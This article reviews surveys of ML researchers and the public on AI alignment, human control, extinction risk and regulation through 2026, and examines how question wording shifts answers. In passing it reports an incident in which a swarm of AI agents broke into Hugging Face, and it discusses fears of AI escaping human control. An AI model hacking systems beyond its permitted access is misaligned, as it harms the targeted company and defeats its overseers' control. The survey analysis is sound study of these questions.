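| Companies should need creators' explicit permission to train AI on their work | 47% (universities), 43% (industry) | 37% |

The 87% combines the 54% of researchers who saw more benefits than risks with about a third who thought the two were balanced, so a large minority were not clearly optimistic.

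The public and researchers were much closer on specific harms. Given a list of possible negative effects, both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The fourth most common choice was worse customer service among the public and less social contact among researchers. In Pew Research Center's American surveys, experts and the public likewise disagreed far more about the benefits of AI than about most of its dangers.

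In the London survey, roughly half of the researchers and half of the public who gave an opinion wanted companies to obtain explicit permission from creators. The public seems less protective of creators overall mainly because 25% of them answered "don't know", compared with about 5% of researchers. Loakman and Lin had found a wide gap on consent for training data, but they offered a yes-or-no choice and recruited much of their public sample online. The London survey also offered an opt-out system as a middle option. The gap on this subject seems to depend a good deal on the question and the sample.

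O'Donovan and colleagues report no matched results about alignment. The closest result is about explanations of AI decisions, where respondents had to weigh a system's accuracy against how well people can understand its reasoning. Researchers cared less about explanations than the British public did. Explanations help people check what a system is pursuing, so this difference is in the same direction as the one on value alignment in 2018 and 2019. But researchers might also value accuracy because they are thinking of uses such as cancer diagnosis, or because they doubt that the explanations are truthful.

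In the same survey, four in ten researchers disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% agreed (Tech Brew, 2025).

### Opinion in 2025 and 2026

More recent evidence suggests that concern about controlling AI has grown, but most of this evidence comes from small or self-selected groups. AI Impacts ran another large survey in 2024. Replying to a forum post by AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Katja Grace, who leads the series, said in July 2025 that the results should be out soon. The latest survey in the article she and her colleagues published that October was still the one from 2023.

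Field's 2025 survey helps to explain how researchers can support work on alignment without thinking about it much. Most of his respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources or their own survival. Russell uses this idea to argue that an AI system with a badly chosen objective could end up competing with people for control.

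The least concerned people in Field's sample also knew the least about alignment concepts, which complicates the idea that knowledge makes people less worried. Field suggests that better communication of the basic ideas would help. It might, but the cause could run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI risk.

In the late summer of 2025, interviewers spoke to 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities about AI that automates AI research. Twenty of them named this as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The fear is that systems could improve their successors faster than people can check them. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive progress than those at the leading companies. The interviewers chose prominent people, so the result is weak evidence of how much of the whole field would agree. The interviews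 are more useful for showing what experts now have in mind. In 2016, alignment was mostly a question about machines decades away, whereas many of these researchers were discussing systems that their own employers were trying to build.

The same fear appears in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed by July 2026. It warns that AI capabilities could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, September 2026) quotes him as writing that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has grasped the stakes.

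A petition shows how many people endorse a view but not how many reject it, because employees who disagreed didn't sign. Signers also didn't commit to slowing down now, and could want a way to slow down while hoping never to use it. Still, more than a thousand signatures from inside the companies show that some employees, as well as outside critics, worry about control.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems.

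The nearest earlier figure comes from a 2023 survey in which AI Impacts asked respondents what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one, and 38% a faster one. Moving from 35% to more than half in three years would be a major change, but it is plausible given how much closer automated AI research has come.

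But the two figures come from different questions, so they don't measure a trend. A researcher could want slower progress on frontier systems and faster progress on medical AI, and so answer the two questions differently. The result also depends on who took part and on whether slowing and stopping were separate options, since many people who would accept a modest delay would oppose a halt. Without those details, the 2026 figure suggests that support for restraint has grown, but it can't show how many ML researchers hold that view.

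## What the public says about AI risk and control in opinion polls

Polls of the public seldom ask about value alignment by name. The nearest questions fall into seven types, some much nearer than others.

| Subject | A typical question | Relation to value alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Human survival | How concerned are you that AI could threaten it? | Misaligned AI is one possible cause, and misuse is another |
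| Human control | How important is it to keep AI under human control? | Close, but control and alignment can come apart |
| Misuse | Do you worry about people using AI to do harm? | Mostly separate, since the AI may do just what its user wants |
| Jobs | Will AI reduce the number of jobs? | Separate |
| Privacy | Does AI help or hurt privacy? | Separate |
| Bias | Do you worry about unfair decisions by AI? | Part of alignment on the broader definitions |
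| Safety rules | Should AI companies have to meet safety standards? | People can support rules because of any of these worries |

AI can be under human control without being aligned, and the reverse is also possible. A company can keep a dishonest accountant under control by checking every invoice, and it can safely leave an honest one unsupervised. Someone who wants AI under human control may doubt that anyone can align it, or may want people to stay in charge however well it behaves.

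### The polls of autumn 2026

The autumn polls followed widely reported incidents, including a July hack in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The researcher surveys date from 2019 to 2024, so we can't tell how much of any gap between the public's answers and the researchers' is due to events in between.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, covers most of the seven types. The university interviewed 1,202 US adults between 24 and 27 September, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). When asked about the danger that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", 73% of respondents were concerned (38% very and 35% somewhat), and 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. With the wording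 "could potentially", even someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can say they are somewhat concerned.

Quinnipiac also asked people which of two dangers concerned them more, and 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Similarly, in 2023 far more ML researchers were concerned about dangerous groups using AI to make weapons than about powerful AI with badly set goals.

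Asking people to choose between two dangers doesn't measure how worried they are about either. Only 27% of Quinnipiac's respondents were unconcerned about human survival or gave no opinion. Even if all of them were among the 52% who chose misuse, about half of that 52% must have been concerned about survival, some perhaps because they expected people to misuse AI.

Support for safety rules was higher still. In the same poll, 91% thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI systems, including 74% who thought it very important. Most (86%) supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) also reports that 81% put safety before staying at the forefront of innovation, while 14% put innovation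 first.

Pollsters mention a drawback in such questions to discourage easy agreement, but most of these respondents hardly saw slower development as a drawback. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Pollsters could set a harder test by asking whether people would give up something they value, such as a lead over China. Claims Journal notes that 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, but it's unclear how they would rank that against safety.

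The question closest to value alignment came from the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, a joint project of The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The center surveyed 2,140 US adults from a randomly recruited panel between 24 and 28 September. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. About as many wanted the government to protect workers. Only about half gave the same priority to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

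That result looks higher than the 56% who called value alignment "very important" in 2018, but the two figures don't show whether concern has risen. The 2018 scale had no "extremely important" option, its question covered tech companies as well as governments, and 15% of respondents said they didn't know.

The London firm Public First polled 2,064 US adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September and asked about human survival. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called the destruction of humanity by advanced AI "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These add up to 63%, the figure in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), though the Tribune rounds it to about two-thirds. The answers combine how likely people think extinction is with how bad they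 think it would be. One person might call a 2% chance of extinction "significant" because the outcome is so terrible, while another might call it small.

In the same poll, 48% thought AI was already "good enough" and wanted a pause in development, while 31% wanted development to continue because of the benefits. About half thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

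CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. A question about this worry is closer to alignment than one about extinction, because it identifies the AI system as the source of the danger and covers harms short of extinction. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

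Opinions about AI's dangers varied by political party. In an Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. Yet similar shares of both parties gave priority to human control, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

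President Trump had played down the dangers of AI and opposed slowing its development, so some people's opinions of him may have influenced their answers to questions about danger or speed. Human control is a less partisan idea, and each side can imagine its own people in charge.

### What people may mean by human control

In August 2026, Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reported that fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI decide on its own about hiring, loans or parole. More would accept AI that assisted with these decisions. Personal use of AI had risen to 68%, from 45% in late 2024, so Americans' caution doesn't come from never having used it.

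One person who wants AI to stay "under human control" may therefore be thinking of a bank manager who approves each loan, another of agents that hack companies, and a third of a future system that nobody can switch off. All three can give the same answer in a poll, but the first is mainly concerned with who makes decisions and might object to an AI system even if it judged every loan application exactly as the manager would.

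The 2018 question had a similar problem because it combined safety, trustworthiness and alignment. AP-NORC's question at least covers a single idea. Pollsters could find out how many of the eight in ten had anything like misalignment in mind by asking them what they feared would happen without human control.

### How the public ranks its worries

In 2018, the public rated all thirteen AI issues almost equally. More recent polls show much larger differences between some concerns, but ordinary harms still score about the same.

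In March 2026, YouGov asked Americans about the effects of technology in general. The shares who were very or somewhat concerned were:

| Concern about technology | US adults |
|---|---|
| Misinformation | 84% |
| Personal privacy | 83% |
| Children's development | 79% |
| Government surveillance | 76% |
| The end of the human race | 41% |

The first four are within eight points of one another, while extinction is far lower. In 2018, the public also gave its lowest rating to the catastrophe on the list, critical systems failures, but by a small margin.

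The catastrophe may have scored so much closer to the other issues in 2018 because that survey asked how important it was to manage each issue, while YouGov asked about concern. People who think a catastrophe is very unlikely can still want someone to guard against it, but they have less reason to be concerned about it.

Concern about extinction was about as common among people who had worked in the technology industry (43%) as among Americans in general (41%). This is mild evidence against the idea that familiarity with technology removes such fears. But few technology workers do ML research, and the question covered any technology, which would include nuclear weapons and engineered viruses.

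People worry more consistently about jobs than about extinction. In a survey with Bentley University, Gallup (2026) found that 79% expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over ten years, up from 73%. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that seven in ten expected fewer jobs, as did 65% in a May poll by CBS News/YouGov (2026). These polls measured expectations, and people can expect job losses without considering them a disaster. However, AP-NORC's respondents wanted the government to protect workers about as much as they wanted it to keep AI under control.

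In a Fox News poll from April, 63% of voters thought AI hurts privacy and 13% thought it helps (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). On job creation, 56% thought it hurts and 21% thought it helps. The public had also rated data privacy highest of the thirteen issues in 2018, though by a tiny margin.

Recent polls offer less evidence about bias. Clearer Thinking, which makes online tools for better reasoning, had people rate sixteen concerns about AI, including inequality and discrimination. Conservatives worried slightly less than others about inequality and discrimination, although political views had no significant effect on overall concern. The suffering of AI systems scored clearly lowest of the sixteen and, like the concern that stood out in YouGov's list, is one that many people find far-fetched.

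### Worries that people raise themselves

Asking people about extinction makes them think about it, at least for a moment. It is harder to find out whether they worry about it at other times or would give up anything else to prevent it.

The magazine *The Argument* asked 3,008 registered voters about AI and their political priorities between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25% of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI.

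By subtraction, only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and made AI a priority. Another 4% or so prioritised AI but didn't think extinction likely, so they must have had other reasons. This means about a third of those who prioritised AI thought it likely to cause extinction, not much more than the share among voters in general.

These results suggest that many people hold this belief loosely, or have not thought much about what would follow from it, but they are not enough to conclude that people don't care. A voter struggling to pay the rent can fear extinction in thirty years and still put prices and healthcare first. Some may also doubt that politicians could prevent it. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job of handling AI.

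AI ranks much higher when people can report any number of fears. Chapman University asks Americans each year what they fear, and in spring 2026 AI entered the top ten for the first time. Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) reports that AI harming the political process came third, after corrupt officials and another world war. AI hurting the economy came seventh, and AI replacing people at work and harming personal relationships were both in the top 25.

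These fears ranked above cyberterrorism, whereas in 2018 Americans considered harm from AI less likely and less damaging than cyber attacks. The surveys used different lists, and "AI harming the political process" is much more specific than the harmful consequences of AI in general, but the change in AI's position is still large. The highest-ranked AI fears were about harm to politics and the economy, which doesn't require an AI system with the wrong goals.

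YouGov interviewed Americans about AI using open questions, then sorted their answers into topics. The second most common topic was information integrity and bias, which included accuracy, fake media and the labelling of AI-generated material. People raised these problems without being given a list, although they knew the interview was about AI.

One weakness of these interviews is that an AI system conducted them. People who dislike AI enough to avoid it would probably have declined, and their worries might have been different. An AI system also wrote the topic descriptions, and human analysts interpreted the results.

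In unprompted answers, the public mentioned misuse and misinformation more often than alignment, as did researchers when asked for their main worry.

### Opinion before and after the incidents

Americans had become more pessimistic about AI before the summer of 2026. The share who expected it to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). It was 53% in September, after that summer's incidents, which is too close to the March figure to show any change.

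Before the summer's hacks, 71% of respondents to an Economist/YouGov poll of 9–11 May already thought AI was moving too fast (YouGov, 2026), compared with 64% in AP-NORC's September poll. The difference probably comes from the pollsters' methods, so it is weak evidence that concern fell after the hacks.

Questions about daily life and speed may miss the effect of the incidents, though, because someone can find a chatbot just as useful as before and still become more afraid of autonomous agents. The best evidence on fear of extinction comes from a question YouGov has repeated. YouGov (2023) asked how concerned people were that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. By September 2026, the shares were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

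Technical causes alone, such as more capable AI or more frequent accidents, don't easily explain why concern rose by 19 points on one side and not at all on the other. National politics may have affected how Americans interpreted the same events. Some of the rise also came before the incidents, since YouGov had already found concern about extinction increasing during 2025.

### Who paid for the polls

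Most of the polls from autumn 2026 come from news organisations or universities. Quinnipiac University worked with its own schools of computing and business on its poll, and Politico, CBS News and *The Economist* each have their own. News organisations want striking headlines but have less reason to want answers that favour one policy. Campaign groups, which choose the questions in their polls, often want a particular answer.

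The AI Policy Institute, which promotes safeguards for advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 through online panels that anyone can join. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), found that 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 6% disagreed. It also found that 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it.

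These questions make agreement easy. Respondents had to agree or disagree with a statement, and some people tend to agree with any statement. The off-switch statement also mentioned no downsides. A third statement, which 84% supported, combined two claims, that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it.

The institute asked more demanding questions elsewhere in the survey. When people chose between two policies, or judged a single proposal for federal oversight, support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78%, which is lower than the figures for control. The institute also published the full wording of its questions.

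The institute's results on control are similar to those of AP-NORC, which had no campaign to promote and found, using a randomly recruited panel, that about eight in ten favoured keeping AI under human control. The institute's respondents don't seem unusually fearful either. In its poll, 56% were more concerned than excited, compared with about half in Pew Research Center's August survey (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). The sponsor therefore probably influenced the poll mainly by choosing which questions to ask and which answers to put in the headline.

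Two older polls for campaign groups need the same caution. Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), which Demand Progress published, asked whether people could use AI in dangerous ways in the next few years. The question gave examples, such as developing biological or nuclear weapons, and 63% said yes. Because these examples may have encouraged people to say yes, the 17% who said no and the 20% who were unsure are more surprising.

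Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Half thought significant harm was very likely without safeguards. People who expect governments and companies to introduce safeguards in time could hold this view and still be fairly optimistic.

Polling from outside these groups also shows demand for regulation. In 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that majorities across the political spectrum thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

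### Outside the United States

Almost all of these polls are American, but most of the researcher samples are international, so differences between the public's answers and the researchers' could be partly due to country.

The British public is also wary. King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over between 16 and 22 April. Of these, 48% would rather avoid technologies based on AI, 41% were afraid of AI, and only 24% thought it was positive for humanity. The summer's incidents can't explain these answers, because the survey predates them.

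YouGov held its open interviews in Britain as well as the US. Misuse and online harms, such as fraud, scams and deepfakes, were among the main topics in Britain. One man in his late fifties or older expected AI to do a lot of good in healthcare but feared war, greed and the manipulation of news. Like the 52% in Quinnipiac's poll, he mostly feared what people would do with AI.

Britain and the United States are too similar to represent the rest of the world. In the 2019 survey, researchers who had studied in China rated value alignment higher than those who had studied in the United States. Those subgroups were small, but the difference shows why the choice of country matters. The gap found in 2018 and 2019 could be wider in an international comparison if the Chinese public rated alignment higher than the American public does, and could shrink or disappear if it rated alignment lower.

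## How question wording changes the answers

The public read two sentences of explanation before rating value alignment, and the researchers read none. The ratings can't show how much the explanation mattered, because the two surveys also reached different people in different years. In a split-sample experiment, which avoids this problem, the survey team divides one sample at random, gives each part a different version of a question, and compares the answers. Each part should contain about the same mix of optimists and pessimists, so if the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording caused the difference.

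Comparing polls by different firms can't isolate the effect of wording in this way. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent polls about AI. Quinnipiac University reached 1,397 American adults by telephone in March 2026, and Ipsos surveyed 2,545 members of an online panel in October. Between the two polls, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). If the October answers were gloomier, the cause could be the wording of the question, the switch from telephone to online, or the publicity around Coxon's post.

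### Three versions of the extinction question

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each researcher got one of three versions of the question at random. Grace gives the exact wordings in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, where she replies to critics of the survey.

| Cause named in the question | Time limit | Researchers | Median answer | Answered 10% or more |
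|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The question about control had twice the median of the other two, but the medians can exaggerate the effect of the wording. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% as soon as half of them answer 10% or more. The share who did so was only four points higher for the question about control than for the basic question. This difference is about 1.7 times its standard error, so it could be chance. The ten-point difference between the question about control and the one with a time limit is 3.7 times its standard error, so chance is a poor explanation for it.

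A split sample can show that wording changed the answers, but not whether it should have. Researchers had good reason to give a lower number when the question set a 100-year limit, because extinction within 100 years is less likely than extinction at any time. The higher number for loss of control is odder, because extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances of any kind. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. The 2022 survey produced the same medians, 5% and 10%, though only about 150 researchers answered each question.

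All respondents also answered a broader question. Assuming that machines would one day outperform humans at every task, they divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5%, and 38% of researchers gave it at least 10%.

### Every task or every occupation

Wording had a much larger effect on forecasts in the same surveys. Some researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, while others estimated this for every *occupation*. The table shows when each group's combined forecast reached a 50% chance.

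| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

A machine that can do every task a plumber does can do a plumber's job, so the forecast date for automating all occupations should be no later than the date for automating all tasks. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why it is so much later.

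The two questions also differed in more than one word. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, researchers forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate may well have led them to choose a later date. The experiment therefore shows the combined effect of these differences, and researchers would need to split the sample further to separate them.

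The answer format also affected the forecasts. Half of the researchers were given certain years and estimated the probability of a milestone by each one. The other half were given probabilities and estimated the years. The first group put a 50% chance of machines that could do every task 34 years away, and the second group put it 17 years away.

### Whether naming extinction suggests the answer

Some researchers objected to the extinction questions altogether. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence who read the survey and declined to take part, argued that such questions promote the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. He also objected that some questions made respondents assume machines would one day outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven, a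 machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He complained that the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen, and that vague talk of it draws attention away from more urgent problems. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from funders who campaign on existential risk.

Grace replied that it is important to know whether most researchers consider extinction a real concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. In the AI Impacts FAQ she adds that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. She also argues that the result is robust because every version of the question had a median of at least 5%.

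The survey's results partly answer the more specific complaints. Only the five-outcome question required researchers to assume that such capable machines would exist, and fewer of them gave answers of 10% or more to it than to any of the three extinction questions. The formats differ, so the comparison can't isolate the assumption's effect, but it gives no sign that the assumption inflated the answers. The question about control specified, though only broadly, how extinction would happen, and researchers didn't give lower probabilities in response.

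In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction distracts people. In three experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Participants were much more concerned about the immediate risks than the existential ones. These results don't support van Erven's worry, though AI researchers might react differently to a long questionnaire.

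Dietterich's main objection is harder to test because all three versions of the question name the outcome. If reading the words "human extinction" added three percentage points to everyone's answer, it would do so in every version, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the effect. The comparison does show that the median of 5% doesn't depend on mentioning control or leaving out a time limit, but it can't show how many researchers would have thought of extinction by themselves.

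All three versions ask about extinction and permanent disempowerment together, so the answers also can't be used to separate the two. Grace acknowledges this and says that researchers often seem more concerned about outcomes other than literal extinction.

Two studies suggest that naming a risk affects how people rate it. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, asked 139 students, most of them in computing or data science, to rate twelve named risks, such as loss of privacy. The students also rated the risk in ten situations described without naming the danger, such as a smart-home assistant learning a user's habits. They were substantially more concerned about the named risks. But every student rated both sets, and a smart-home assistant is only one of many threats to privacy, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of naming.

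The other evidence comes from open questions, which people answer in their own words. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, cites an earlier study in which about 7% of American and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI when describing risks. When University College London asked ML researchers for their main worry, few named extinction.

However, a prompted answer isn't necessarily wrong. If a researcher who has never considered extinction thinks for a minute and writes 5%, his opinion is hasty, but he could have written 0%.

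All three versions also asked for a percentage. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then estimated AI's existential risk in the form "1 in X". Estimates given this way were nearly a million times lower than those given as percentages; a millionfold drop would turn 2% into 1 in 50 million.

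Grace doubts that this explains the researchers' answers. She argues that someone who means 0.0001% and wants a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave numbers similar to or slightly higher than everyone else's. This is a good reply to the idea that people were just rounding up, but it is less convincing for people who had no number in mind and picked one that sounded small. Giving a random half of the researchers the "1 in X" format would help settle this.

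### Middle answers in polls of the public

Answer options can matter as much as the question. In the June 2026 Pew Research Center poll that Roser cites, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, 34% chose good, 55% chose harm, and only about one in ten chose neither. The negative groups are almost the same size, but Quinnipiac's positive group is nearly four times as large as Pew's.

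Many people in Pew's middle group seem to lean positive when they have to choose. About 25 of the group's 37 points would have to move to the positive side to match Quinnipiac's 34%. But someone can expect AI to do more good than harm without being excited about it, and the polls also differed in month and method. To measure the effect of the middle answer properly, a poll would have to offer it to only a random half of its sample.

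Even if everyone who chose the middle answer in Pew's poll had chosen "more excited" instead, the total would have been 46%, still below the 52% who were more concerned. More people were negative than positive in all five polls. In the Ipsos poll, for instance, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% "extremely good". *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* reports that in earlier surveys, too, many people chose a middle answer when they could, and concern still outweighed excitement.

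The same calculation gives a less certain result for experts. In Pew's 2024 survey, 47% of them were more excited than concerned, 15% were more concerned than excited, and 38% were in the middle. If all of the middle group leaned towards concern, a small majority of experts (53%) would be concerned.

Wording can also affect comparisons over time. Roser reports that concerned Americans outnumbered excited ones by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026. But in 2021 Pew defined AI before asking about "artificial intelligence computer programs". Pew treats the results as one trend. The wording alone is unlikely to explain such a large change, but it could explain some of it.

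### Experiments on how AI is described

Zhang and Dafoe tested the effect of wording in the same 2018 survey in which the public rated value alignment. They randomly split the sample into thirds and asked each third how far they agreed that one of "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" requires careful management. The results were almost identical, with 84% agreeing about AI and 82% agreeing with each of the other versions. *General attitudes toward AI*, a chapter of the survey report by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes the experiment, and the report's *Appendix B* gives the percentages.

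GovAI's *Appendix C* shows that writing "robots" instead of "AI" lowered average agreement by 0.09 on a scale from −2 to 2, with a standard error of 0.05. Writing "AI and robots" lowered it by 0.03. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. When the survey asked whether AI would create or destroy jobs, the answers also did not differ detectably between versions of the question that mentioned 10 years, 20 years, 50 years or no period.

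Single words can still change the answers. The statement about "careful management" left little room for an effect because hardly anyone opposes it. In another experiment in the survey, 36% of one random group said that Google Search uses artificial intelligence, 52% of a second group said that it uses automation, and 22% of a third said that it uses robotics. These words refer to different things, and respondents distinguished between them.

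Zhang and Dafoe also asked the same people whether they supported developing AI and, separately, "high-level machine intelligence", a far more capable kind. Support for the more capable kind was 0.24 points lower on a scale from −2 to 2, about twelve times the standard error. Respondents could therefore rate an item about alignment differently depending on whether its wording makes them think of a chatbot or a machine that outperforms people at most work.

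In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes opinions about it. Between January and May 2026, they recruited Americans through the website Prolific. Participants answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of excerpts from articles, and then answered again. The researchers randomly assigned them to read about large language models or recommendation systems, in either human-like or plain language, or about catastrophic dangers from AI. For example, the human-like version stated that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". After the researchers removed people who did badly on reading tests, 815 participants remained, including 97 who had read about the dangers.

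Human-like language made little or no difference. When the team combined the results for both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on twelve of thirteen measures, including agreement with statements about humans losing control of AI. (On the remaining measure, about how good AI would be at teaching, the evidence was inconclusive.)

The articles about dangers gave readers a more negative view of AI's impact on society and made them less confident that testing can make AI safe. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which show how many times better the data fit a change than no change. The factor was about 147,000 for AI's impact on society and 37 for safety testing. The result for opinions on losing control of AI was inconclusive, even after participants read several pages about catastrophe. The group of 97 may have been too small to reveal a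 modest effect.

These changes are weaker evidence about wording than the comparison of human-like and plain language. Hou and colleagues compared people's answers before and after the reading, without a control group that read something neutral. Some readers may have guessed what the researchers expected of them. The questions about safety testing also changed after the reading, so one set may simply have prompted more doubt. The result for the question about society is more reliable because that question was the same both times.

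### Wording effects compared with the gap on value alignment

None of these experiments varied the wording of the value alignment item, but they give a rough idea of how far wording can move an average once we convert their effects to the same scale from 0 to 3. A scale from −2 to 2 is four points wide, so we reduce its effects by a quarter. For the extinction questions, we count each researcher who crossed the 10% line as moving one step on the importance scale, which is only a guess at how the two compare.

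| Change in wording | Who answered | Approximate effect, 0–3 scale |
|---|---|---|
| "Robots" instead of "AI" (careful management) | US public, 2018 | 0.07 |
| Loss of control instead of a 100-year limit (extinction) | Researchers, 2023 | 0.10 |
| "High-level machine intelligence" instead of "AI" (support) | US public, 2018 | 0.18 |
| **Gap between researchers and the public on value alignment** | **Both, 2018–2019** | **0.20** |

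The smallest effect is about a third of the gap. The largest is nearly as big as the gap, but it comes from changing the question's subject as well as its wording. The forecasts moved far more, but a date can move by decades, while a rating can move by three points at most. So wording could plausibly explain much of the gap on alignment, but a minor wording change probably couldn't explain all of it.

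Wording can create a gap between the public and researchers only if the two groups read different texts or react differently to the same text. They read different texts in 2018 and 2019, so the first step would be to give both groups the same one. If the explanation had raised the public's rating by 0.10, removing the explanation would halve the gap.

Removing the phrase "in the next 10 years" seems the likeliest way to close the rest of the gap between the public's and researchers' ratings of alignment, because researchers who saw alignment as important but distant could then rate it higher. The public's rating might not rise as much, since its answers about jobs hardly changed with the time period in the question. Removing the phrase would probably matter less today, because researchers now expect advanced AI sooner.

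Describing the problem in plain words could also raise the researchers' rating. In Field's survey, only 47% of experts knew the alignment problem "well" or "fairly well", so the phrase "aligned with human values" may have meant little to many of the others. A question could instead ask about AI systems that do exactly what people asked for but not what they wanted. Members of the public might rate this higher too, but their rating has less room to rise, because about two-thirds of those who gave one in 2018 had already chosen "very important".

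To reverse the gap, a rewording would have to raise researchers' ratings further relative to the public's. A technical item about AI systems that pursue flawed substitutes for their designers' goals might do this, because researchers would recognise a common fault and many other people would be unsure what it meant. But the answers would partly reflect familiarity with jargon. Mentioning extinction or an AI takeover would more likely widen the gap, since in 2023 most researchers attributed concerns about future AI risks largely to misunderstandings of the field.

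A split sample could test these predictions. The best design would give both versions of a question to both researchers and the public. Dreksler and colleagues did this with two answer formats in their forecasts of AI systems that can feel, and they also had respondents guess how each group would answer. In both formats, each group thought that the other would expect such systems sooner. The same kind of check could show whether the gap on alignment remains when the wording changes.

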